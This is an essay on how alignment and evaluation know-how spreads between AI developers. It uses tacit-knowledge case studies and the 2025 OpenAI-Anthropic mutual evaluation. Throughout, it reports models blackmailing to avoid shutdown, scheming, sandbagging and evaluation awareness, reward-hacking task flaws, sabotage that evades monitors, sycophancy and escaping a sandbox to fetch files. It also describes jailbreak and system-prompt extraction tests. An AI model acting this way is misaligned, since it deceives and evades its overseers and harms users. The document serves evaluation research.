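# Joint Model Evaluations and Staff Secondments as Ways of Passing On Alignment Know-How

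## Alignment know-how and how it passes between organisations

Alignment is the work of making an AI model behave as its builders intend, and of checking whether it does. Developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, do most of this work in-house, then publish papers, code and long reports on what they found. They sometimes also let a rival run its own tests on their model, a government institute examine it before release, or an evaluator from a non-profit spend a few weeks inside the company. Staff also move between organisations, either for a few months or permanently.

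Organisations usually let outsiders in to find out whether a particular model is safe. Doing so may also pass on alignment know-how, the practical skill of making models behave as intended and checking whether they do, though this effect is harder to see. Some of this know-how has probably never been written down. If so, an organisation could read every paper in the field and still lack part of the skill, which it would have to learn from people who have it.

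### From training to a verdict

Developers first train a model to predict text in a very large collection of documents. They then write a document describing how the model should behave. According to Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), the standard approach is to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on demonstrations that match this document. Developers usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

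That outline doesn't specify which demonstrations to write, and the choice matters a great deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. Another dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. Most of its effect came from having Claude rewrite each draft answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate went back up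 to 19%.

Other organisations can copy the published method more easily than the judgment behind it, such as which explanation of the blackmail to test first or when to distrust a good score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Someone had to suspect, despite the low blackmail rate, that the training had not fixed the underlying cause.

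The first choice in designing a test is what it should show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A footnote leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment, which is the most important question here.

The tester next chooses a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model carries out a task. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting a model to show its strongest or most revealing behaviour in a test. A poor harness can hide an ability completely, so any low score could be due to poor testing rather than a limit of the model.

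Tests produce far more output than people can read, so evaluators use auto-graders, which are models or programs that score another model's answers in place of a human. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe building one in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. In their example, models had scored suspiciously badly on a batch of cybersecurity tasks. They read a few of the records, found that the model had sometimes declined to go on, and searched the rest for phrases such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed refusals that were worded differently, so they replaced it with a model-based grader and four categories of refusal. At first the grader sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading it, and they had to rewrite its instructions. Grading qualities such as harmfulness or tone is also difficult because human raters often disagree about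 the right answer.

Evaluators therefore still read transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines a transcript as the log of a model's activity on a task: the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its calls to tools and what the tools returned. The reasoning, or reasoning trace, is often the most informative part and the one developers guard most closely. Knowing which transcripts to read is a skill. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the model found a shortcut, and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, in addition to extensive review by other models, and the whole assessment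 took "many person-days of expert time".

Last, someone has to decide what the result means. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate dropped to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. Results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because it may then behave differently. OpenAI cites a test by the evaluation group Apollo that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning traces showed signs that it recognised the alignment test. Evaluators have to judge how much reassurance to take from the correct answers, since the score alone does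 not settle this.

### Tacit knowledge and its three kinds

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. Polanyi also applied the idea to research. As the introductory essay *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains, informed guesses and hunches guide a scientist's exploration, and they need not be expressible in propositions.

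Much tacit knowledge is less mysterious than this makes it sound. The sociologist Harry Collins began his work on the subject by studying scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides such knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that the other person needs it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences".

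Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which a person can do without being able to describe how.

People acquire collective tacit knowledge by living in a group and picking up its standards. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the society that eats the bread. Collins holds that science could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge.

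The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a learner. Until someone spells it out, even relational knowledge has to be learned through social contact with the person who has it. So teaching something successfully in person does not prove that a better manual could not have taught it.

Collins's essay does not discuss alignment work, so I am inferring from how the work is done which of these kinds of knowledge occur in it. Somatic knowledge can hardly matter much, since the work happens at a keyboard. Relational knowledge is very likely common. A good example is the auto-grader that continues the task instead of grading it. A team that has met this problem once will word its later prompts to prevent it, and may never think to tell anyone. Dubois and colleagues did write it down, but they also observe that much of what evaluators know about reading logs is in blog posts and internal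 reports. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that, with their own training methods, others may find that "implementation details matter in ways we haven't documented".

Judging the severity of misbehaviour seems more like the baker's case. An outside partner was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, from which the model could send code to an external compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to reach. The partner called this a borderline case, and Anthropic rated its severity as low because the model had hidden nothing, had altered nothing outside the evaluation and did not seem to be hunting for vulnerabilities. These criteria are sensible, but an evaluator presumably learns how much weight to give each one, and when resourcefulness becomes misalignment, through many such discussions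 with colleagues.

The collective label is the less certain of the two. When raters disagree, the cause may simply be a vague scoring guide, which Dubois and colleagues advise clarifying with definitions, worked examples and intermediate grades. If newcomers who study the improved guide come to score as experienced raters do, the missing knowledge was relational rather than collective.

### The channels

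Codification means turning know-how into documents, code or tools that others can use without meeting the people who have it. Two channels rely on it. The first is publication, which covers papers, blog posts and the system cards that developers issue with new models. Publication has limits. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the earlier card, because the results depended on things like internal test frameworks, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices across the industry.

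Shared tools go further, since they do part of the work for their users. Anthropic has released Petri, in which AI agents create test situations for other models, and Bloom, which generates sets of tests for a chosen trait. The guide by Dubois and colleagues comes with a tool called Inspect Scout. NIST, the US standards agency, says the guide's advice draws on evaluators' experience across different projects.

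The remaining channels involve some contact between organisations:

- Mutual evaluation is an arrangement in which two developers each run their own tests on the other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.
- Pre-deployment access is access to a model that an outside body receives before the public does. The outside body is often a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
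- An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works for a time inside a developer, with access to its staff and internal systems.
- A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation, after which the employee returns to the first employer.
- In a job move the employee does not return.

The table shows what the visiting or receiving side can typically access through each channel. The entries are approximate because terms differ between agreements.

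| Channel | Public model | Unreleased model | Reasoning traces | Training details | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes | No | Excerpts | What the authors choose to print | No |
| Shared tools | Yes | Only the user's own | Only where the user already has them | No | Seldom |
| Mutual evaluation | Yes | If both sides agree | If both sides agree | Seldom | Some, around the tests |
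| Pre-deployment access | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Seldom | Some, around the tests |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes | Yes | Usually | In part | Yes, for weeks |
| Secondment | Yes | If the host allows | If the host allows | If the host allows | Yes, often for months |
| Job move | Yes | Yes, at the new employer | Yes, at the new employer | Yes, at the new employer | Yes, indefinitely |

Some developers have given outside evaluators more access. OpenAI has made reasoning traces available to METR and Apollo since GPT-5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents.

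The last column matters most because a tester can have full access to an unreleased model, including its traces, without ever seeing how the people who trained it decide what to worry about. Someone who changes jobs leaves the old employer's models and files behind but brings years of experience making such decisions.

### What would count as a transfer

Know-how has passed by contact if the recipient afterwards does something it could not do from the documents alone. Suppose a safety institute has the published guide and the open tool, but its auto-graders still disagree with experienced readers. A specialist from a developer then joins the team for two months. Know-how has passed if the institute builds reliable graders for new tests and continues to do so after the specialist leaves. Merely handing over a folder of good prompts would not count, because the folder is itself a document.

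Public evidence will seldom fully meet this standard, which requires some record of what the recipient could do beforehand and some reason to think it would not have learned the same thing alone in the same few months. Organisations rarely publish either, so a lack of evidence for transfer is weak evidence that none took place. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the visitor may have had little to teach or the host may have lacked absorptive capacity (an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge, which depends on what it already knows).

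Two other outcomes are much easier to document and easy to mistake for a transfer of skill. One is that a developer learns a fact about its own model, as in the sandbox incident. The partner told Anthropic what Fable 5.1 had done, and a follow-up search showed that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations had missed, and it has since added measures of sandbox escape to its automated audit. That addition comes closer to a transfer, because the company now tests for something it had overlooked. Still, Anthropic had lacked a reason to write such a measure before, and nothing in the account suggests that it had been unable to.

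The other is public credibility. The same system card rates the risk from the model's ability to speed up AI research as low, and adds that METR's external testing produced findings consistent with that assessment. Such agreement gives readers more reason to believe the developer, even if neither side has learned anything about how the other works.

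## When written accounts are not enough: evidence from laboratories and firms

Researchers have hardly studied how alignment know-how moves between organisations. Sociologists and economists have studied the same question in physics laboratories, weapons programmes and steel mills for about fifty years, and their findings are the best guide available.

### A laser nobody built from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The equipment was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

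Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, mainly by asking each one for the names of others. He interviewed the people there and later visited five North American laboratories that had played a part. The laser suited this kind of study because it is easy to tell whether a laboratory has succeeded in building one.

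Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. Go-betweens were no help unless they had built the laser themselves. Twice, people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

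In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working model would have built a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory wasted perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to do so, and found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

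Rivalry made it harder for laboratories to learn from one another. Nearly every laboratory told Collins that visitors were welcome, but some scientists answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. The most generous source was a government laboratory so far ahead of the universities that it had little to lose by sharing.

Collins is careful to claim only that nobody succeeded using the literature alone, which is weaker than claiming that nobody could. He picked a new, experimental field because it would show tacit knowledge clearly, and he calls it untypical. Some of the papers also left out details on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. A laboratory that can phone a colleague also has little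 reason to keep working from the literature alone, so the study cannot show how long that would have taken.

### The ringing sapphire

Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time once struck. They measure this as the quality factor, or Q. For about twenty years, a team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999.

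In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. Many scientists would have given up on him, but the Glasgow team kept going. They had never seen a high Q measured, but a week of working beside Checkhov had convinced them that he knew what he was doing. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week, with some ninety hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million.

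A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which makes this the clearest case of transfer in the literature covered here.

They had learned a collection of small habits. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any friction damps the ringing and lowers the measured Q. Glasgow had used steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine Chinese silk. He kept the thread very short, which wasted fewer set-ups, and on exploratory runs he pumped the chamber down for only half as long, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. He greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team found that some people's skin worked much better than others', and their notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease". Above all, he was patient. When several runs gave the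 same Q, the Glasgow team would have accepted it, but he kept making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a diagram showing a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic. The right amount of grease is hard to specify in writing, and the book did not convey how long to persist. Collins suggests a partial remedy that takes little effort, which is for papers to report how many months and failed runs the first success took, and how many runs a success takes now.

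In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported its own replication, using tungsten wire, so personal contact was not the only way to replicate the result. Glasgow might eventually have worked out alone what it learned from the visits, in which case they saved it a good deal of time.

### Bomb design, where much of the know-how is in software

Nuclear weapons design is closer to alignment work than lasers and greased thread are in one respect, because much of the knowledge is in computer programs. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes a study for which he and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, American designers relied on simulation programs, known as codes, of 100,000 to a million lines each.

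Designers still needed experience to use the codes, because all of the codes involved approximations and designers had to know which ones to trust. Some quantities could not be worked out from theory, so the laboratories estimated them from nuclear tests and adjusted the codes to fit. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Even a correct prediction was only weak evidence for a model, because several different models could account for the same overall result and some of them would fail in other circumstances. The interviewees said that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty. Younger designers took their simulation results to senior colleagues, who judged whether to believe them. One designer had tried to put all of this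 knowledge in a classified textbook but found it "too dynamic" to write down.

An obvious weakness of such interviews is that experts have good reason to say that a manual could not replace them. These experts had even more reason, because they were facing a ban on nuclear testing.

The history of copying the atomic bomb gives some independent support. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists set out simply to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. That delay is hard to interpret, since making plutonium in a country wrecked by war took an enormous effort whatever the designers knew. Britain also took longer than the original project, although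 several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. If working alongside experts passes on the skill, Britain should have had an easier time. One explanation is that the American project had split the work among thousands of specialists, so a few returning scientists could bring back only part of it.

Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret experiment in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper, and much of the skill that MacKenzie describes is needed to turn a design into a working device. He and Spinardi also concede that newcomers can learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power, and that there may be simpler ways to make a crude weapon.

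### Absorptive capacity, and why good practice sticks

In the laser study, how many visits a laboratory needed depended partly on what its people already knew. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory, looking at someone else's laser, saw that its success depended on the inductance of a transformer that everyone thought insignificant. He credited his previous experience for this, and a less experienced visitor would have missed it.

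Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal turned this observation into a general theory in their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*. They argue that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognise the value of outside knowledge, absorb it and use it. Research therefore both produces results and enables the firm to learn from other people's results. Having some absorptive capacity also makes it easier to develop more, so a firm that stays out of a fast-moving field may later be unable to tell which developments matter and may never catch up.

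Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, tested absorptive capacity against rival explanations for why good practices are hard to transfer between units of a company. He studied 122 attempted transfers in eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. For each transfer he sent questionnaires to the source, the recipient and a third party, and 271 came back. He measured how strongly nine possible barriers were associated with difficulty in the transfer.

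Szulanski found that three barriers to transferring a practice mattered more than lack of motivation. The recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, at 0.54, followed by causal ambiguity, meaning that nobody can say exactly why the practice works, at 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the two sides, at 0.33. Managers usually blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or dislike of ideas from elsewhere, but the recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18 and the source's only 0.05.

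The ranking of the barriers is more reliable than the numbers. The main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, but the same three barriers ranked highest in a second version that used 142. The data are correlations between people's impressions, and the sample included few transfers that failed outright. The bigger problem for rival AI developers is that units of one company are not supposed to compete with each other, so the low weight of the source's motivation there gives little reason to expect the same between competitors.

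A later study qualifies the advice to bring people together. *Overcoming Stickiness* (2016), which examined 116 transfers in eight companies, found that early use of methods suited to exchanging tacit knowledge made a transfer easier when the causes of success were unclear, but harder when the two sides already had a difficult relationship.

### When rivals trade know-how

Competitors sometimes teach each other. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ten of the firms, the four largest and six chosen at random, traded process know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct rivals. The eleventh, Quanex, did not, and was included because others had named it as an exception. An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another mill whom he had met at a conference. That person would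 help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and if the caller seemed likely to be able to return the favour. Some mills trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

von Hippel (1986), in *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, analyses such trades as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating but both lose if both cheat. A simplified version needs only two numbers. Suppose that two firms each have one useful secret. A secret is worth *r* to any firm that uses it, and a further *e* to a firm that has it exclusively.

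| What the firms do | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | If *r* = 10, *e* = 4 | If *r* = 10, *e* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2*r* | 2*r* | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Neither shares | *r* + *e* | *r* + *e* | 14 and 14 | 25 and 25 |
| Only A shares | *r* | 2*r* + *e* | 10 and 24 | 10 and 35 |

Sharing benefits both firms only when *r* is greater than *e*, meaning that using a second secret is worth more than keeping the first one exclusive. Even then, each firm would do better in a single exchange by taking the other's secret and keeping its own. The prospect of more trades gives both firms a reason to share. In the first example, a cheat gains 4 once and then loses 6 in every later round, because the other firm stops sharing. If each round brings new secrets of the same value, honest trading is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is greater than *e*/*r*, here 40%.

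This fits what the mills did. A small saving in energy or labour is worth having even if a rival has it too, and with about forty producers in the country, it matters little if one competitor becomes more efficient. But know-how for making an exclusive product loses much of its value once a rival has it. One mill earned an extra $140 a ton because it alone could roll a particular shape, at a time when a ton of ordinary wire rod cost about $284 to make. It kept the method to itself for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an association meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Helping a firm that has nothing to offer in return is never worthwhile, since the giver only loses *e*, and von Hippel's interviewees repeatedly said that exchanges had to be reciprocal. Quanex said that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, and that secrecy was normal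 among its real competitors, the makers of specialty steel.

The evidence is self-reported and mostly comes from telephone interviews. In less systematic enquiries, Von Hippel found that know-how trading was common in aerospace but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals.

Frontier AI has far fewer competitors than steel had, which probably makes exclusive knowledge more valuable and trades less likely. Alignment know-how may be a partial exception. If an accident with one company's model would lead to regulation or public anger against all of them, a developer gains when its rival becomes safer. If that gain is larger than *e*, the developer is better off sharing its know-how even if it gets nothing in return. But methods for making a model behave as intended often make it a better product as well.

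### Unwritable, or only unwritten?

In all of this evidence, people failed to learn from existing documents, but that does not rule out better ones. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), by the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray, argues that most of what people call tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, because writing it down would cost more than it is worth to those who have it. A group may even share a complete "codebook" that its members absorbed so long ago that nobody consults or mentions it. Outsiders who see them working without instructions then wrongly conclude that none exist.

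The laser study supports the case for written accounts better than its reputation suggests. The scientists who wrote the early papers left things out on purpose, and the length of a lead is easy to write down once someone knows that it matters. Collins mentions a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group was trying to build a laser from it, though they first phoned the authors and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins's sapphire paper, which distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge, has similar evidence. He thinks the deepest kind, which people use without knowing how, played no real part in the transfer, because the two groups already shared a scientific culture.

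In their reply, *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002), Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall separate knowing facts and principles, which writing conveys well, from knowing how to do something, which it conveys only in part. Readers already need some skill to use a written description of a skill. They also question whether codifying more knowledge is always an improvement.

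The failed textbook is their best support among these cases. The economic explanation fits it poorly because the book would have been classified, so secrecy was no obstacle, and a government that spent fortunes on bomb design could surely have afforded an author. Still, this was one person's attempt, and "too dynamic" might only mean that the book would have gone out of date before anyone finished it, which would be the kind of cost that Cowan and his colleagues have in mind.

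The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy. If cost is the only obstacle, a funder who wants alignment know-how to spread should pay experienced people to write manuals, which can reach everyone at once. But if Johnson and his colleagues are right, the manuals will disappoint readers who have never done the work. Alignment teams also face new models every few months, so much of what they know may not stay useful long enough to be worth writing up, even if all of it could be written down.

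### What copies in alignment work

An alignment evaluation involves no physical handwork such as greasing a thread. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge, which covers anything that people can store and copy impersonally, including computer files. Harnesses, grader prompts and training data all qualify. Two teams with the same files, model version and settings can run the same test and get nearly the same numbers. This removes a class of problems that held up the laser builders, and it is a reason to expect alignment know-how to transfer more easily than theirs did.

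The files do not include a judgment about what the numbers mean. Bomb designers had excellent programs and still took years to learn when to trust the results. Their models could fit one set of results and fail elsewhere, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleadingly good blackmail score is a close parallel. Alignment teams have one great advantage, because a newcomer can run thousands of trials in an afternoon and learn from them, while bomb designers could run only a limited number of very expensive tests.

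The newcomer learns more when the trials reveal mistakes, and tests for misbehaviour often do this less well than the sapphire experiment did. Almost every error in that experiment lowered the reading, so the Glasgow team could see that they were failing, and a high number was good evidence that they had got it right. Tests of what a model can do are similar, since poor elicitation usually lowers the score, although a model that exploits a flaw in the task can raise it. In tests for misbehaviour, however, errors often make the result look better. If the scenario is unconvincing, or the grader misses what it should catch, the tester finds little misbehaviour and the model looks safe, which is the result everyone was hoping for.

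Collins calls a more general form of this problem the experimenters' regress. When scientists disagree about what the right result is, they cannot use the result to decide who did the experiment properly. Laser builders never faced this, because a working laser showed that they had built it properly. Alignment researchers can partly avoid the problem by training a model to have a known fault and checking whether a team finds it. Without such a test, a beginner has few ways to discover that a reassuring score is wrong. The most practical may be to have an experienced evaluator read the same transcripts.

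## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's models, in the best-documented mutual evaluation so far. Both published their results on 27 August. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, describes the aims as finding blind spots in each company's own testing and showing how leading developers could work together on safety.

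Newer models have since replaced every model in the exercise, so the results no longer describe current models. The published accounts are still useful because they record where testers from one company misjudged, or nearly misjudged, a model built by the other. If testers lack know-how that the model's builders have, the gap should show up in these mistakes and near-mistakes.

### What the companies agreed to do

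Each company agreed to run its own tests on models the other had already released and publish the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer. Both companies also reported results for their own models for comparison.

The testers used application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send requests to a model. OpenAI (2025) used Anthropic's public API and left Claude's reasoning on in most tests. Each company also relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because a filter might have stopped a test question before the model could answer it. OpenAI notes that relaxing such safeguards is common practice in tests of dangerous abilities.

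OpenAI does not mention unreleased models, training data or visits to the other company's offices in its account. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, was not part of the exercise. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a version of o3 that OpenAI had already released. VentureBeat reports that this was because o3-pro did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

Both companies wanted to know what the models tend to do in difficult situations, but neither tried to estimate how often such situations arise in ordinary use. A high rate of misbehaviour in these tests therefore does not mean that users would have encountered it often.

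### OpenAI's tests of Claude

One of the four areas OpenAI tested was the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put the standing instructions of the business deploying it (the system message) above what a user types. In a simple test, testers hid a password in the system message and then tried to talk the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score of 1.000. In a harder test with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In longer conversations where a user kept pushing the model to break its instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models.

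Claude did less well in the tests of jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model produces content it should refuse. OpenAI used a version of StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, with about 1,200 prompts made from 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variants each. The four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models) resisted most of them, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more often. Claude scored a little below OpenAI's reasoning models, though much of that gap later turned out to be a scoring error. In another test, the model played a maths tutor who had to guide a student without revealing the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, which OpenAI called "arguably surprising".

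OpenAI tested for hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, by asking models without web access for details about real people and giving them short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. The Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, so they made few false statements but were also less useful. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The companies seem to have differed mainly in how sure they thought a model should be before it answers, and less in how much their models knew. Refusal rates also varied a lot by subject, with Sonnet 4 declining about a third of the history questions and 81% of the music questions.

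The fourth area was scheming, where a model deceives people or works against them to reach a goal. OpenAI and Apollo had built 13 simulated work assignments that put the model under pressure. In one, a supervisor grants access to a restricted tool only if the model promises not to use it, and breaking the promise would later produce a much better result. In another, the model is given an impossible software repair, and the testers check whether it reports success anyway. The testers ran each assignment 100 times per model and averaged the scheming rates. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini schemed about as much, so reasoning did not reliably reduce scheming. Overall, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

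### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic's methods were more open-ended. According to an online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions, many long and set in unusual circumstances. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny medical care. Finally, an investigator agent examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time, deciding for itself what to look into.

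The models differed most in how much they cooperated with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about making drugs or biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally cautious, and Opus 4 resisted fairly well but not always.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was more widespread. Some models endorsed delusional beliefs, including paranoid ones, held by simulated users. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, usually after first pushing back. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that o3 was the only model for which Anthropic did not report a problem with sycophancy.

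Every model sometimes attempted blackmail to keep itself running when the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. All of them also occasionally blew the whistle when they had broad permission to act and found large-scale crime inside their simulated organisation. Opus 4 blew the whistle most often, by a small margin.

Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out sabotage unnoticed. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mainly because they were generally better at long tasks. After an adjustment for general ability, o4-mini looked relatively good at sabotage. Without that adjustment, the success rates would have made Claude appear to have a special talent for evading oversight.

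Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its Opus 4 on most measures. However, o3 wrongly refused in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic said it was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

A company that writes its own tests can easily arrange a comparison that favours its own model. Both accounts are therefore more credible because each company reported some results in which the rival's model beat its own.

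### The grader that marked good answers as failures

The StrongREJECT result best shows what it takes to test an unfamiliar model properly. OpenAI used an auto-grader to give each of some 1,200 answers per model a "badness" score. By this measure, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were slightly easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors by hand. In one prompt, a landlord who despises several groups of people asks what to say to prospective tenants without breaking discrimination law, and adds rules meant to prevent a refusal. Sonnet 4 declined bluntly, and the grader correctly counted this as resistance. Opus 4 ignored the prejudice and listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, such as credit checks and rental history, applied equally to everyone. The grader counted this as a failure, even though the answer gave no help with discrimination.

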